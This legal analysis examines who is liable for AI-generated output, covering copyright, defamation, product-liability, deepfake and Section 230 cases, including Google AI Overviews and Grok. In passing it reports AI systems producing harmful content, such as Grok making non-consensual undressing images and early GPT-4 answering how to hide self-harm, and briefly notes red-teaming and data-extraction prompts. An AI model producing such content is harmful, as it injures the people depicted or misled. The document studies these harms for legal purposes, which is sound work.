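American courts ask a similar question when they consider volitional conduct. Copyright infringement there requires no intent, but since *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) many courts have required that the defendant itself perform the act of copying. Under this rule, which protected the cable company in *Cartoon Network*, a company that only runs a system others use to copy is not a direct infringer. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), however, the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television was itself performing the programmes, although subscribers chose what to watch. The majority relied on Aereo's close resemblance to a cable company, and lower courts have continued to require volition in other cases.

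A chatbot fits neither precedent well because its user starts the process but doesn't pick an existing recording. A judge who focuses on who started the process will favour the company, while one who focuses on who determined the content will favour the copyright owner.

The best-known American rulings on AI training did not have to decide whether the company or the user is responsible for a model's output. As LG München I recounts, the plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not allege that the model's output copied their books, and in *Kadrey v. Meta* even prompts designed to extract training data produced no more than about 50 words. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York let novelists pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their books infringed copyright, but his ruling was about whether the summaries were similar enough to the books.

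The Munich judges also said how American law would treat Suno if it applied. In their view, which they supported with an American treatise, the company's training data, architecture and training made a "material contribution" to the songs and, because the prompts were so open, amounted to direct infringement. American courts do not have to follow a German court's reading of American law, and the Munich judges gave little weight to the volition cases.

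Who did the copying matters more now that *Cox v. Sony* has made it very hard to hold a company liable for its customers' infringement. Copyright owners now have a strong reason to argue that the company did the copying itself.

### Google's AI Overviews

Another chamber of the Munich court applied the speech theory in a case about a damaged reputation. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the search results. In January 2026 somebody searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview mixed the publisher up with other companies. It began with "Yes", described subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered letters, and included advice on what to do about them.

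None of the linked pages made that connection. The Overview's leading source was a law firm's warning unrelated to the publisher. The publisher complained to Google by email and then through its online form, before going to court alongside a subsidiary that the Overview had also named.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which under German case law has to act only once somebody has told it of an obvious violation. It also argued that the links showed readers the information came from others, and that readers knew to check what an AI produced. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) held that the Overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims found on none of the pages. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the system that had written it.

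The search words already suggested a scam, so this was a leading request on the Olsen ladder. That did not help Google, because the judges held that the case was about Google's answer, not the user's question. They also thought Google could compare an Overview with the pages it drew on, at least after a complaint. That is a much smaller job than checking a chatbot's answers in near real time, which OpenAI's expert in *Walters* had called infeasible.

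The Munich court also rejected the argument that readers should check the Overview themselves. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The judges added that if everyone had to treat Overviews as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This is almost the opposite of *Walters*, where OpenAI's warnings helped defeat the claim, but the facts differ because the Munich court found no notice of unreliability in the Overview.

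Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the liability theory highly unusual. The remedy was modest. The court granted an interim injunction, which requires no proof of fault in German law, but awarded no damages and refused to ban two of the statements the publishers had objected to. Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

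Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court sided with Google's argument in another case about AI search results. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the Berlin judges expected users to understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites, and saw the operator as supplying a technical framework. The firm considers this view closer to how AI search works. But the Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the court was asking whether the summary was the operator's own commercial communication. A summary can fail that test and still be a false statement for which the operator is responsible. The Berlin reasoning is also more persuasive when the summary is accurate, because a claim that appears on none of the source pages is hard to call a summary of them.

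*Wolf River Electric v. Google*, filed in Minnesota in 2025, raises the issue under American defamation law. Wolf River, a solar company, alleges that Google showed searchers an Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, which was untrue, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Its claim for damages is stronger than Walters's, because he conceded that he suffered no harm. But to recover damages, Wolf River must prove that Google was at fault, which the Munich publishers did not have to do. It may also have to overcome Section 230.

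### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The product liability version of this view had its first important test in a Florida case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its characters' words.

On 21 May 2025 Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not convinced her that words strung together by a language model qualify. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent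 content. Google also stayed in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

Conway's distinction suits this view because a missing age check is the company's doing, no matter how much of the conversation the user wrote. Users of Character Technologies' app can write a lot of it, since they invent many of the characters and write every other line of a role-play. A court would struggle to assign each sentence of such a conversation to an author, but under Conway's approach it can ask whether a child should have been in the conversation.

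Expression is hard to separate from design in a language model. A chatbot's sexual remark to a child is an expression within the app, and it is also a result of how the company trained the model. Conway did not have to decide whether such a remark counts as expression or design. Olsen would have a harder case than Garcia, because the only thing wrong with the answer about her is what it expresses.

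The ruling also left open the main factual questions, including whether the design was defective and whether it caused the death. No court decided them, because in January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies, the founders and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The ruling is a trial judge's preliminary order, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

### When the user supplies the harm

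The main objection is that the argument weakens as the user supplies more of the harmful content. The company chooses the data, trains the model and earns revenue in the same way whether a customer asks who Olsen is or pastes in a finished accusation for a poster. Yet hardly anyone would call the poster the company's statement. Critics argue that because these facts are the same in both cases, they can't be what makes the company responsible.

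Supporters can concede the poster example and keep most of their position. The Munich rulings rely both on the company's choices and on a prompt that left the content open, and the second condition isn't met when the model repeats the user's sentence. On this view, the company is responsible for whatever the model adds. If the user asks the model to continue the sentence about the $4,000 and it invents an arrest, the company is responsible for the claim about the arrest and the user for the claim about the theft.

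The reply extends even to sexual deepfakes. xAI says Harwood planned everything, but the photographs he uploaded were ordinary, and Grok generated the nudity. The company's share of the harmful part of the output is therefore large. The critics' best answer is that Harwood asked for the nudity, whereas nobody at GEMA told Suno what tune to write.

In the product form of this view, by contrast, authorship is irrelevant. A car maker can still face a claim over bad brakes even though the driver chose the road, and a company that sells an image editor can foresee that some customers will upload pictures of people they know. The company can therefore be responsible even when the user supplied most of the content, provided that a reasonable design would have prevented the harm. The argument is weakest in the case of Olsen and the poster, because a program that refused to print any accusation it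 couldn't verify would be useless to the reporter with court papers.

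## The view that responsibility follows control and is shared by fault

The middle view gives more weight to who could have prevented the harm, and how easily, than to who wrote the harmful output. A party has control if it could have reduced the risk. Each party is responsible for its own faults, meaning its failures to take precautions that a reasonable person or company in its position would have taken.

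If a customer asks a model who Marta Olsen is and it replies that she committed theft, the company might have been able to prevent this by training the model to admit that it knows nothing about her. If the customer then repeats the accusation to his neighbours without checking it, both he and the company may be at fault. If another user supplies the accusation and has the model turn it into a poster, the company can take hardly any precaution that wouldn't also stop honest posters, so the user is responsible.

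A user's guilt doesn't excuse a company's poor precautions, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't excuse the security firm that left the door open. People who argue about authorship tend to overlook this because they treat authorship as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the user contributed reduces the company's share. If Terry Harwood planned every picture that xAI accuses him of making, he is thoroughly to blame, but that doesn't make Grok's safeguards any better.

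### Paying attention to how the system works

Henderson and colleagues argued for something close to this in 2023, before any court had ruled in *Walters*, *Garcia* or *GEMA*. They opposed general immunity for AI companies but also warned against broad liability. They wanted the law to take account of how a model works and to reward investment in particular safety mechanisms.

Henderson and colleagues start from red teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find out what harm it can do. OpenAI's testers, for example, found that early versions of GPT-4 would readily answer a question about how to hide self-harm. A company that has run such tests knows about specific dangers and can work on them. It can restrict a model to quoting from documents, have it look facts up before answering, train it further on people's ratings, filter the output, or teach it not to answer when it doesn't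 know. Henderson and colleagues found ways to reduce the risk, but no perfect fix, among these. They asked courts to consider which designs a ruling would encourage. A rule that made companies pay only for dangers they knew about, for instance, would favour those that never tested.

This approach makes a case hard to prove. Mark Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless, and most victims know little about a model's design. The standard of care also changes quickly, since a filter that was unrealistic in 2023 may be ordinary now. A court therefore has to judge the company by what was available when the harm happened.

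The 2023 article deals mainly with text, and mainly with defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. Since then, *Garcia* has made product liability a possible basis for claims, and lawmakers have turned to image tools. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a shift among American states from penalising people who make or share deepfakes to restricting the tools, with laws in Minnesota, Texas and California. A Dutch court has gone further and ordered a company to prevent harmful images without deciding whether it was liable for them.

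### The economics of shared precaution

Economists have a standard method for analyzing accidents that two parties can each help to prevent. They add what everyone spends on precautions to the expected harm that remains (the probability of each injury multiplied by its size). The best arrangement has the lowest total. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out much of this method in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). American judges have used a similar comparison since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand suggested, in a case about a barge that broke loose, that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

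Suppose an image editor causes expected harm of $100,000 a year to people whose photographs its users upload. The host can install a filter that costs $20,000 a year and prevents 70 per cent of the harm. The users can also take precautions, such as asking the people in the photographs for consent and keeping others off their accounts. These precautions cost them $6,000 in time and trouble and halve whatever harm is left.

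| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Users' care only | $6,000 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| Filter only | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $26,000 | $15,000 | $41,000 |

The total is lowest when both take care. If the law makes users pay for all the harm, a filter would cost the host $20,000 and save it nothing, so the host wouldn't install one. The users would still take care, and the total would be $56,000. A host might install the filter anyway to protect its reputation. In theory the users could also pay for it, since it would save them $35,000, but the users who cause the most harm don't want a filter, and the people in the photographs aren't customers.

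If the host pays for all the harm instead, it installs the filter, because $20,000 for the filter plus $30,000 in compensation is less than $100,000. The users then have no reason to spend $6,000 on being careful, and the total cost is $50,000. The host can get some users to be more careful by suspending reckless ones, but it can't see whether somebody asked for consent.

A rule based on fault gives both the host and the users a reason to take care. A host without a filter must pay for at least the $35,000 of harm that the filter would have prevented even with careful users, which is more than the filter costs. Careless users must pay for at least the $15,000 of harm that their care would have prevented, which is more than the $6,000 cost of taking care. Both therefore take care, and the total falls to $41,000. How a court divides the bill when both have been careless is a separate matter.

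The rule has two drawbacks. The last $15,000 of harm falls on the victims, because nobody was at fault for it. Shavell also pointed out that courts applying a fault rule look at how carefully people do something, and seldom at how much they do it. Under a fault rule, unlike strict liability, a host with a reasonable filter pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it has little reason to ask whether it should offer the feature to everyone.

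This changes if users can't pay what they owe. Suppose they can cover only a tenth of it. Being careless then costs them $1,500 with the filter, instead of $15,000, and $5,000 without it. Both amounts are less than the $6,000 it costs to take care, so users take no care either way, and the filter prevents $70,000 of harm instead of $35,000. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. It strengthens the case for putting a duty on the host, and a host's right to recover its losses from the user doesn't solve it.

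A civil suit is as ineffective against a user nobody can identify as it is against one without money. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony that more than half of the victims of such abuse do not know who did it. The threat of prison can deter people who have nothing to lose in a civil suit, but only if the police can find them. Hosts can be out of reach too, and a duty to filter has little effect on an anonymous "nudify" website with no assets.

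### Offlimits v. X.AI

The Amsterdam case concerns the image-editing feature that made Grok notorious. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures posted there with Grok. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), X offered an "Edit image with Grok" option on any picture a user came across, and Grok offered a button to share the result on X. The user did not need to own the photograph or know the person in it.

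The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images covers the period up to 8 January. According to testimony to Minnesota's legislature, quoted in the state's brief, these images were created at a rate of 190 a minute and made up about 65 per cent of all pictures created. That implies a total of about 4.6 million pictures. The Center extrapolated from a sample, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity or unlawful material, so the figures indicate the scale of the problem but are not a count of offences.

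X restricted the feature to paying users on about 9 January and announced technical limits on 14 January. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that the feature could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. On 4 February Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, demanded that xAI and X stop the generation and distribution of such images, and it sued after getting no reply at first.

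On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual abuse images of children. On 9 March, after the two sides met, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok produced one without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits also submitted pictures of a fictional girl who it said looked about 14. The judge found one of the pictures clearly sexualised but left open whether it was illegal.

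The companies answered that they had repeated the prompts and that the version of Grok built into X had refused them. The judge found their position inconsistent, because they had said that generating child abuse material was impossible but also argued that nobody could guarantee full compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned an under-age person, because such prompts were prohibited. It was also unclear why their measures covered the website and X but apparently not Grok's separate app.

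xAI also argued that the user generates the images and merely "uses Grok as a tool". The judge dealt with this in paragraph 4.21 without deciding who the author was. Even if xAI was not liable, a court could still order it to act, because xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images. The grounds for a ban were sufficient whether or not xAI was independently liable alongside the users. European law has long allowed orders of this kind against intermediaries, but here the court applied the idea to a company whose own model draws the picture.

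On 26 March 2026 the court banned xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also banned the production and distribution in the Netherlands of material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people, and the Irish company that runs X in Europe may not offer it while Grok breaches either ban. To secure compliance, the court ordered each company that disobeys to pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

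The ruling was an interim injunction, and Offlimits had not asked for damages. The judge said it was plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse, but this was a provisional view reached after one hearing. A court asked to compensate a particular woman would still have to decide the question that paragraph 4.21 leaves open. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports no appeal.

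The ruling supports the middle view's claim about control more than its claim about fault. A duty based on fault would require reasonable safeguards and tolerate occasional failures. The Dutch order requires the companies to prevent abuse altogether, although xAI had said that nobody could guarantee this. The judge replied that if abuse was as impossible as the companies claimed, they had no penalties to fear. That was a fair answer to companies that had made such a claim, but the same reasoning would be harsh on a host that had promised less and tried harder to prevent abuse.

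### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota has written a similar duty into a statute. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify a picture with it, or nudifying one for them. To nudify a picture of an identifiable person is to show an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that it belongs to that person. The statute also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service.

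The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The statute does not penalize the user who asked for the picture, although other laws may apply.

The statute takes account of the user's contribution in one respect. Its ban does not apply to a service that requires the user's "technical skill", defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the output. Someone who spends an evening altering a photograph by hand in Photoshop is outside the ban, and so is Photoshop's maker for that use. If the user types a sentence and the software does the rest, the duty falls on whoever controls the software, even if the idea was the user's.

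xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It objected that the definition of intimate parts takes in body parts that people routinely show in public, as Fortune (2026) reports, and that the law has no exception for art, science, journalism or consent. One of its examples, according to Gizmodo, was an AI picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also complained that a company can be liable without knowing about an image, even if it forbids such images and enforces its rules. It argued that Minnesota could rely on existing laws against sharing deepfakes instead.

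The state used the tool argument in its reply. xAI's complaint had called Grok's image generator a tool and described its output as images and videos "that users create". If so, the state argued, the speech belongs to the users, and Minnesota is only regulating what a tool can do. xAI also cannot easily speak for users who want to nudify people, since it bans them and has begun to sue them. An AI company that calls its model a tool to avoid liability therefore weakens its own claim to free speech. Minnesota can accept that the user creates the picture and still put the duty on the company.

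No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's anti-nudification law is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI emergency relief on 31 July because it had waited almost three months after the signing and then filed its motion three days before the law took effect. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, again citing the delay. He found no irreparable harm and held that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over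 xAI objection*.

The state could enforce the ban for only four more weeks. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS. The judges may doubt the law, or they may have disagreed with Frank about the urgency.

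### Blocking too much

Critics of control-based duties fear that hosts will refuse lawful requests as a precaution. Suppose, for example, that the $20,000 filter also blocks harmless requests, such as a swimwear designer's sketches on a model who has agreed to them. If users take care, the filter prevents $35,000 of harm, so it is worth having only if the lost pictures are worth less than $15,000 to the people who wanted them. The host will give that loss too little weight, because it has to pay for the harm but loses only what users would have paid for the pictures, and most of the pictures' value goes to the users.

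Large penalties make the imbalance worse. If a host earns ten cents on a picture and risks the full $500,000 for an unlawful one, it loses money on average once more than one picture in five million leads to the maximum penalty. Few filters are that accurate, so the cautious choice is to switch the feature off. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the company had changed Grok there before the September ruling. This shows that the law changed the product, but it doesn't show how many lawful pictures people could no longer make.

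Minnesota answers that the ban is narrow and the lost uses are easy to replace. xAI admitted that it can disable nudification selectively, so the ban doesn't threaten family photographs or colouring pages. Adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take a photograph. The state argues that satire is exempt because no reasonable person would take it for real. It also says that the harm occurs when the software makes the picture, before anyone shares it, so laws against sharing come too late, like "setting out buckets" in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

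The point about timing is persuasive, especially when the victim can't identify the user. The claim that the ban is narrow is less persuasive. The state's own brief says the law covers a realistic picture of a clothed person wearing a Speedo. On that reading, a shop that lets customers see themselves in its swimming trunks could face the same penalty as an app for undressing classmates, even though the customers consented. The exemption for satire is also doubtful, because a picture can be a political joke and still look real.

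A consent exception would remove the shop's problem, although the host would then need some way to check consent. A defence for hosts that take reasonable precautions would reduce over-blocking more, since a host would know when it had done enough. It would also bring the law closer to the fault principle, under which a company that took every reasonable precaution isn't to blame when a determined user gets past its safeguards. However, victims would have to argue about which precautions were reasonable, while the company held most of the evidence.

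A filter can recognise a nude picture far more easily than a false accusation in text, so a reasonable host might filter pictures strictly and accusations hardly at all.

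## Whether Section 230 covers output built on a user's input

In American courts, a company that is immune under Section 230 often ends a lawsuit at the first motion, before the victim can demand its records or the court considers authorship, control or fault. It is uncertain whether Section 230 applies when the model's answer starts from something the user typed.

### "Another information content provider"

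Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 because of a dispute over a message board. Judge Alex Kozinski recounts the history in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of libellous messages on its financial board because Prodigy deleted other messages for bad taste. CompuServe had escaped a similar claim because it had no chance to review what it carried. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not check them all, so after the two cases the safest policy for an online service was to delete nothing. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some bad posts without becoming liable for the rest.

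Section 230 bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

A hosted chatbot very likely qualifies as an interactive computer service, which is roughly any service that gives many people access to a server. A defamation claim also treats the company as a publisher. The remaining question is whether the harmful information came from "another" information content provider, as the statute requires. The company is protected if the information came only from the user, but if the company is responsible for part of its creation, it is also a provider and loses the protection for that information.

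Two parties can both be providers of the same sentence or picture. In the Roommates case, the dissenting judge showed that the website's subscribers had created their own profiles. Kozinski agreed but said this made no difference, because the website had helped to develop them. The company also argued that each subscriber took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that a cinema's projectionist pushes the last button before a film appears, but this doesn't make him its sole producer. Proving that a user wrote the prompt therefore shows that the user is a provider, but doesn't rule out that the AI company is one too.

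Section 230 protects users as well as companies. Suppose a customer asks an honest question about Marta Olsen, believes the answer about the theft and posts it on a neighbourhood forum. The customer may be immune because the information came from another provider, the AI company. The California Supreme Court applied the law this way in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), where a woman had reposted an article somebody else had written. If the customer is immune, Olsen could sue only the company.

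Section 230 doesn't cover some claims, including federal criminal charges and intellectual property claims. It would not have blocked GEMA's copyright case against OpenAI if GEMA had sued in America. A person whose face appears in a deepfake may also want to use the intellectual property exception, since many states give people a right to control the commercial use of their likeness. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, limits the exception to federal intellectual property, so these state claims don't qualify there. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that the exception also applies to state intellectual property claims.

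### What counts as developing content

Read loosely, "developing" content could include almost anything a website does with it, even putting it in a list. Courts use the material contribution test so that the exception for developing content doesn't eliminate the immunity. The test grew out of cases about dating, roommate-matching and gossip websites.

*Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003) concerned a fake dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, which somebody in Berlin had created with her photographs and home address. The profile suggested that she wanted rough sex, and she received obscene and threatening messages. The impostor had picked some of the answers from menus in the dating site's long questionnaire. The Ninth Circuit held the site immune because the user alone had chosen what to put in the profile.

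Roommates.com also used a questionnaire, but it lost most of its immunity in 2008. The site matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and what they would accept in a roommate. Two housing groups alleged that this violated laws against discrimination. Judge Kozinski held that the site had developed the answers, at least in part, because it required users to give them and supplied the possible answers. He wrote that a website loses its immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct".

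The site kept its immunity for another part of the same page, where it invited subscribers to describe themselves in their own words and some wrote discriminatory things. As EFF, the digital rights group, explains in its summary of the case, an open comment field is a neutral tool. The court therefore divided each profile by content and assessed each part separately. It also reinterpreted *Carafano*, reasoning that the dating site had deserved to win because it did nothing to encourage the lies about the actress, not simply because a user had supplied the content.

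Kozinski also considered a website that edits its users' messages. The site can correct spelling or cut length and stay immune. But if a user writes that somebody did not steal an artwork and the site deletes the "not", the site loses its immunity because it created the libel. A language model that rewrites somebody's notes is doing similar editing.

*Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) concerned whether a site operator who encourages users' posts can be held liable for them. Users of a gossip site, TheDirty.com, wrote that Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals, had slept with the team's players and had sexually transmitted infections. The site's operator chose which submissions to publish and added a mocking comment of his own. A jury awarded Jones $338,000, but the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed. It held that material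 contribution means "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful". The operator did not meet that standard by selecting and enjoying accusations that users had made. He could have been liable for his own comment, but Jones had not sued over it.

### A neutral tool

The best argument for immunity is that a model works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, make this point and note that the output depends on the user's input. Courts have protected tools of that kind for years, even when a company knew that some customers abused them.

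The statute gives this argument some support. The services it protects include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. When Frederick Riehl pasted a lawsuit into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, the model was digesting content. If the lawsuit had been libellous, OpenAI could fairly have said that the libel came from someone else.

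*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) also helps the companies. Google's search results had shown Colin O'Kroley's name next to the words "indecency with a child". The words came from a different court case listed beside his, and Google's software had cut the text so that the two seemed connected. The Sixth Circuit held Google immune. Google's software had created a false impression that no human author intended, but every word it displayed came from somebody else's page.

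Supporters can also appeal to the law's purpose. A host that answers millions of questions a day cannot check every answer, just as Prodigy could not check every post on its message boards, and it might offer a worse service if each answer could lead to a lawsuit.

The argument against immunity is that a model usually produces sentences that nobody gave it. The definition covers anyone responsible for creating the information and doesn't mention intent. Neutrality towards the user's aims may show that the company meant no harm, but the company can still create a false statement. The comparison with Prodigy is also weaker than it looks, because an AI company has to worry about what its own model writes rather than about messages written by strangers.

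Justice Neil Gorsuch touched on the issue in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", a list drawn from the statute. He took such output to be unprotected, but he said so while questioning a lawyer, whom he asked to assume the point. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark is not binding precedent.

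Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in March 2023 that it doesn't protect what a generative model creates. Cox reasoned that the law protects a service only if the service didn't help create the content. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute 27 years after passing it, because Congress voted only on the text. Cox's reasoning is still sound, because it closely follows the statute's definition.

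AI companies have been hesitant to rely on Section 230. OpenAI did not base its defence in *Walters* on it, though it has since raised it as a defence in *Raine*.

### Bouck and Suddeth

The closest rulings are about advertisements. On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided two cases in which scammers had advertised on Facebook and Instagram to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks. Meta, which owns both platforms, claimed Section 230 immunity in both cases. Seeborg rejected the claim in *Bouck v. Meta* and mostly accepted it in *Suddeth v. Meta*.

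The investors in *Bouck* saw advertisements in which a well-known Wall Street strategist, Savita Subramanian, seemed to endorse an investment club with returns of 30 to 40 per cent a day. The advertisements led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told the investors to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days and then fell to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

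The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length from the March order, which describes the three Meta advertising tools that the investors blamed. Flexible Format sets an advertisement's layout and placement. Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's own pictures and text in different ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to create new text and images. The investors alleged that the swindlers had used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

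Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who prompted Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions with that phrase. It also produced one for people tired of living from paycheck to paycheck, with a promise the journalist had not written of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have produced such language without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that it was "still the creation of Meta".

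Meta called its tools neutral. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), Seeborg answered that a service may structure the information its users provide but may not create it.

Under *Jones*, the test is who was responsible for what made the content unlawful, and Meta's software wrote the false statement that attracted the victims. Critics can fairly object that this statement, about a proven system, is ordinary advertising copy that would be harmless from an honest business. It was fraudulent only because the swindlers had no such system, which they knew, while the tool lacked that information. On this view, the illegality came entirely from the swindlers. The objection has some force, but it is an argument about fault. Whether Meta knew the statement was false is a separate question from whether it was responsible for what made the content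 unlawful.

Seeborg also thought a jury could infer that Meta knew of the fraud, because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed its review. He suggested that Meta might have known earlier, when a swindler asked its tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. If other courts agree, the user's prompt will sometimes help the victim show what the company had reason to know. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, finds Seeborg's reasoning about knowledge superficial. He argues that it is hard to determine when a machine "knows" something, and that companies now leave a great deal of screening to machines.

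In a similar fraud, swindlers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, along with invented quotations, to sell shares in a company called Pheton. The shares lost about 90 per cent of their value within minutes. Suddeth and other advisers sued Meta for spreading the advertisements. In their complaint, however, they said that the swindlers had made and uploaded the advertisements, while Meta had approved them and used its software to find the people most likely to respond.

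Seeborg called that only "facilitation" in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He reasoned that the swindlers alone decided to use Suddeth's face and invent his endorsement, and that Meta's tools for distributing advertisements were neutral as to content. He distinguished *Bouck* because the investors in that case had alleged that Meta's AI produced the fraudulent content, which nobody alleged in *Suddeth*.

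The two rulings therefore depended on what each complaint said about who made the advertisements. This is difficult for victims, who can't tell from an advertisement whether the advertiser or Meta's AI wrote it. The advisers complained that Meta had the full facts. Seeborg gave them 21 days to amend their complaint, but without Meta's records they would have had to guess who wrote the advertisements.

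Some courts would also disagree about *Suddeth*. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. A federal judge in Philadelphia, who must follow that ruling, might therefore have let Suddeth's claims go further than a judge in San Francisco could.

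### How much Bouck is worth

On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 statute that bars large class actions alleging securities fraud under state law. The investors had gotten past Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements in the advertisements. That argument made theirs a securities case, because the statements allegedly led people to buy shares. Goldman calls this a familiar "switcheroo" in the western states' courts, in which plaintiffs overcome the immunity with a theory that then defeats their claim.

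A company that loses Section 230 immunity has to defend itself on other grounds, but it can still win. Roommates.com lost its immunity in 2008 and won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that federal housing law doesn't apply to people choosing roommates.

The dismissal rested on a securities statute and was unrelated to the March ruling's reasoning, which other judges can still adopt. But the ruling doesn't bind them. One trial judge made it, assuming the allegations were true, in a case over which he later found he had no jurisdiction. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar cases in July on the same securities ground. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that investors in two related cases appealed in August, but the appeals court can decide whether the securities statute applies without mentioning Section 230. The investors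 could instead sue under federal securities law. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* warns platforms of this, while Goldman doubts the investors will try, because such claims are hard to plead.

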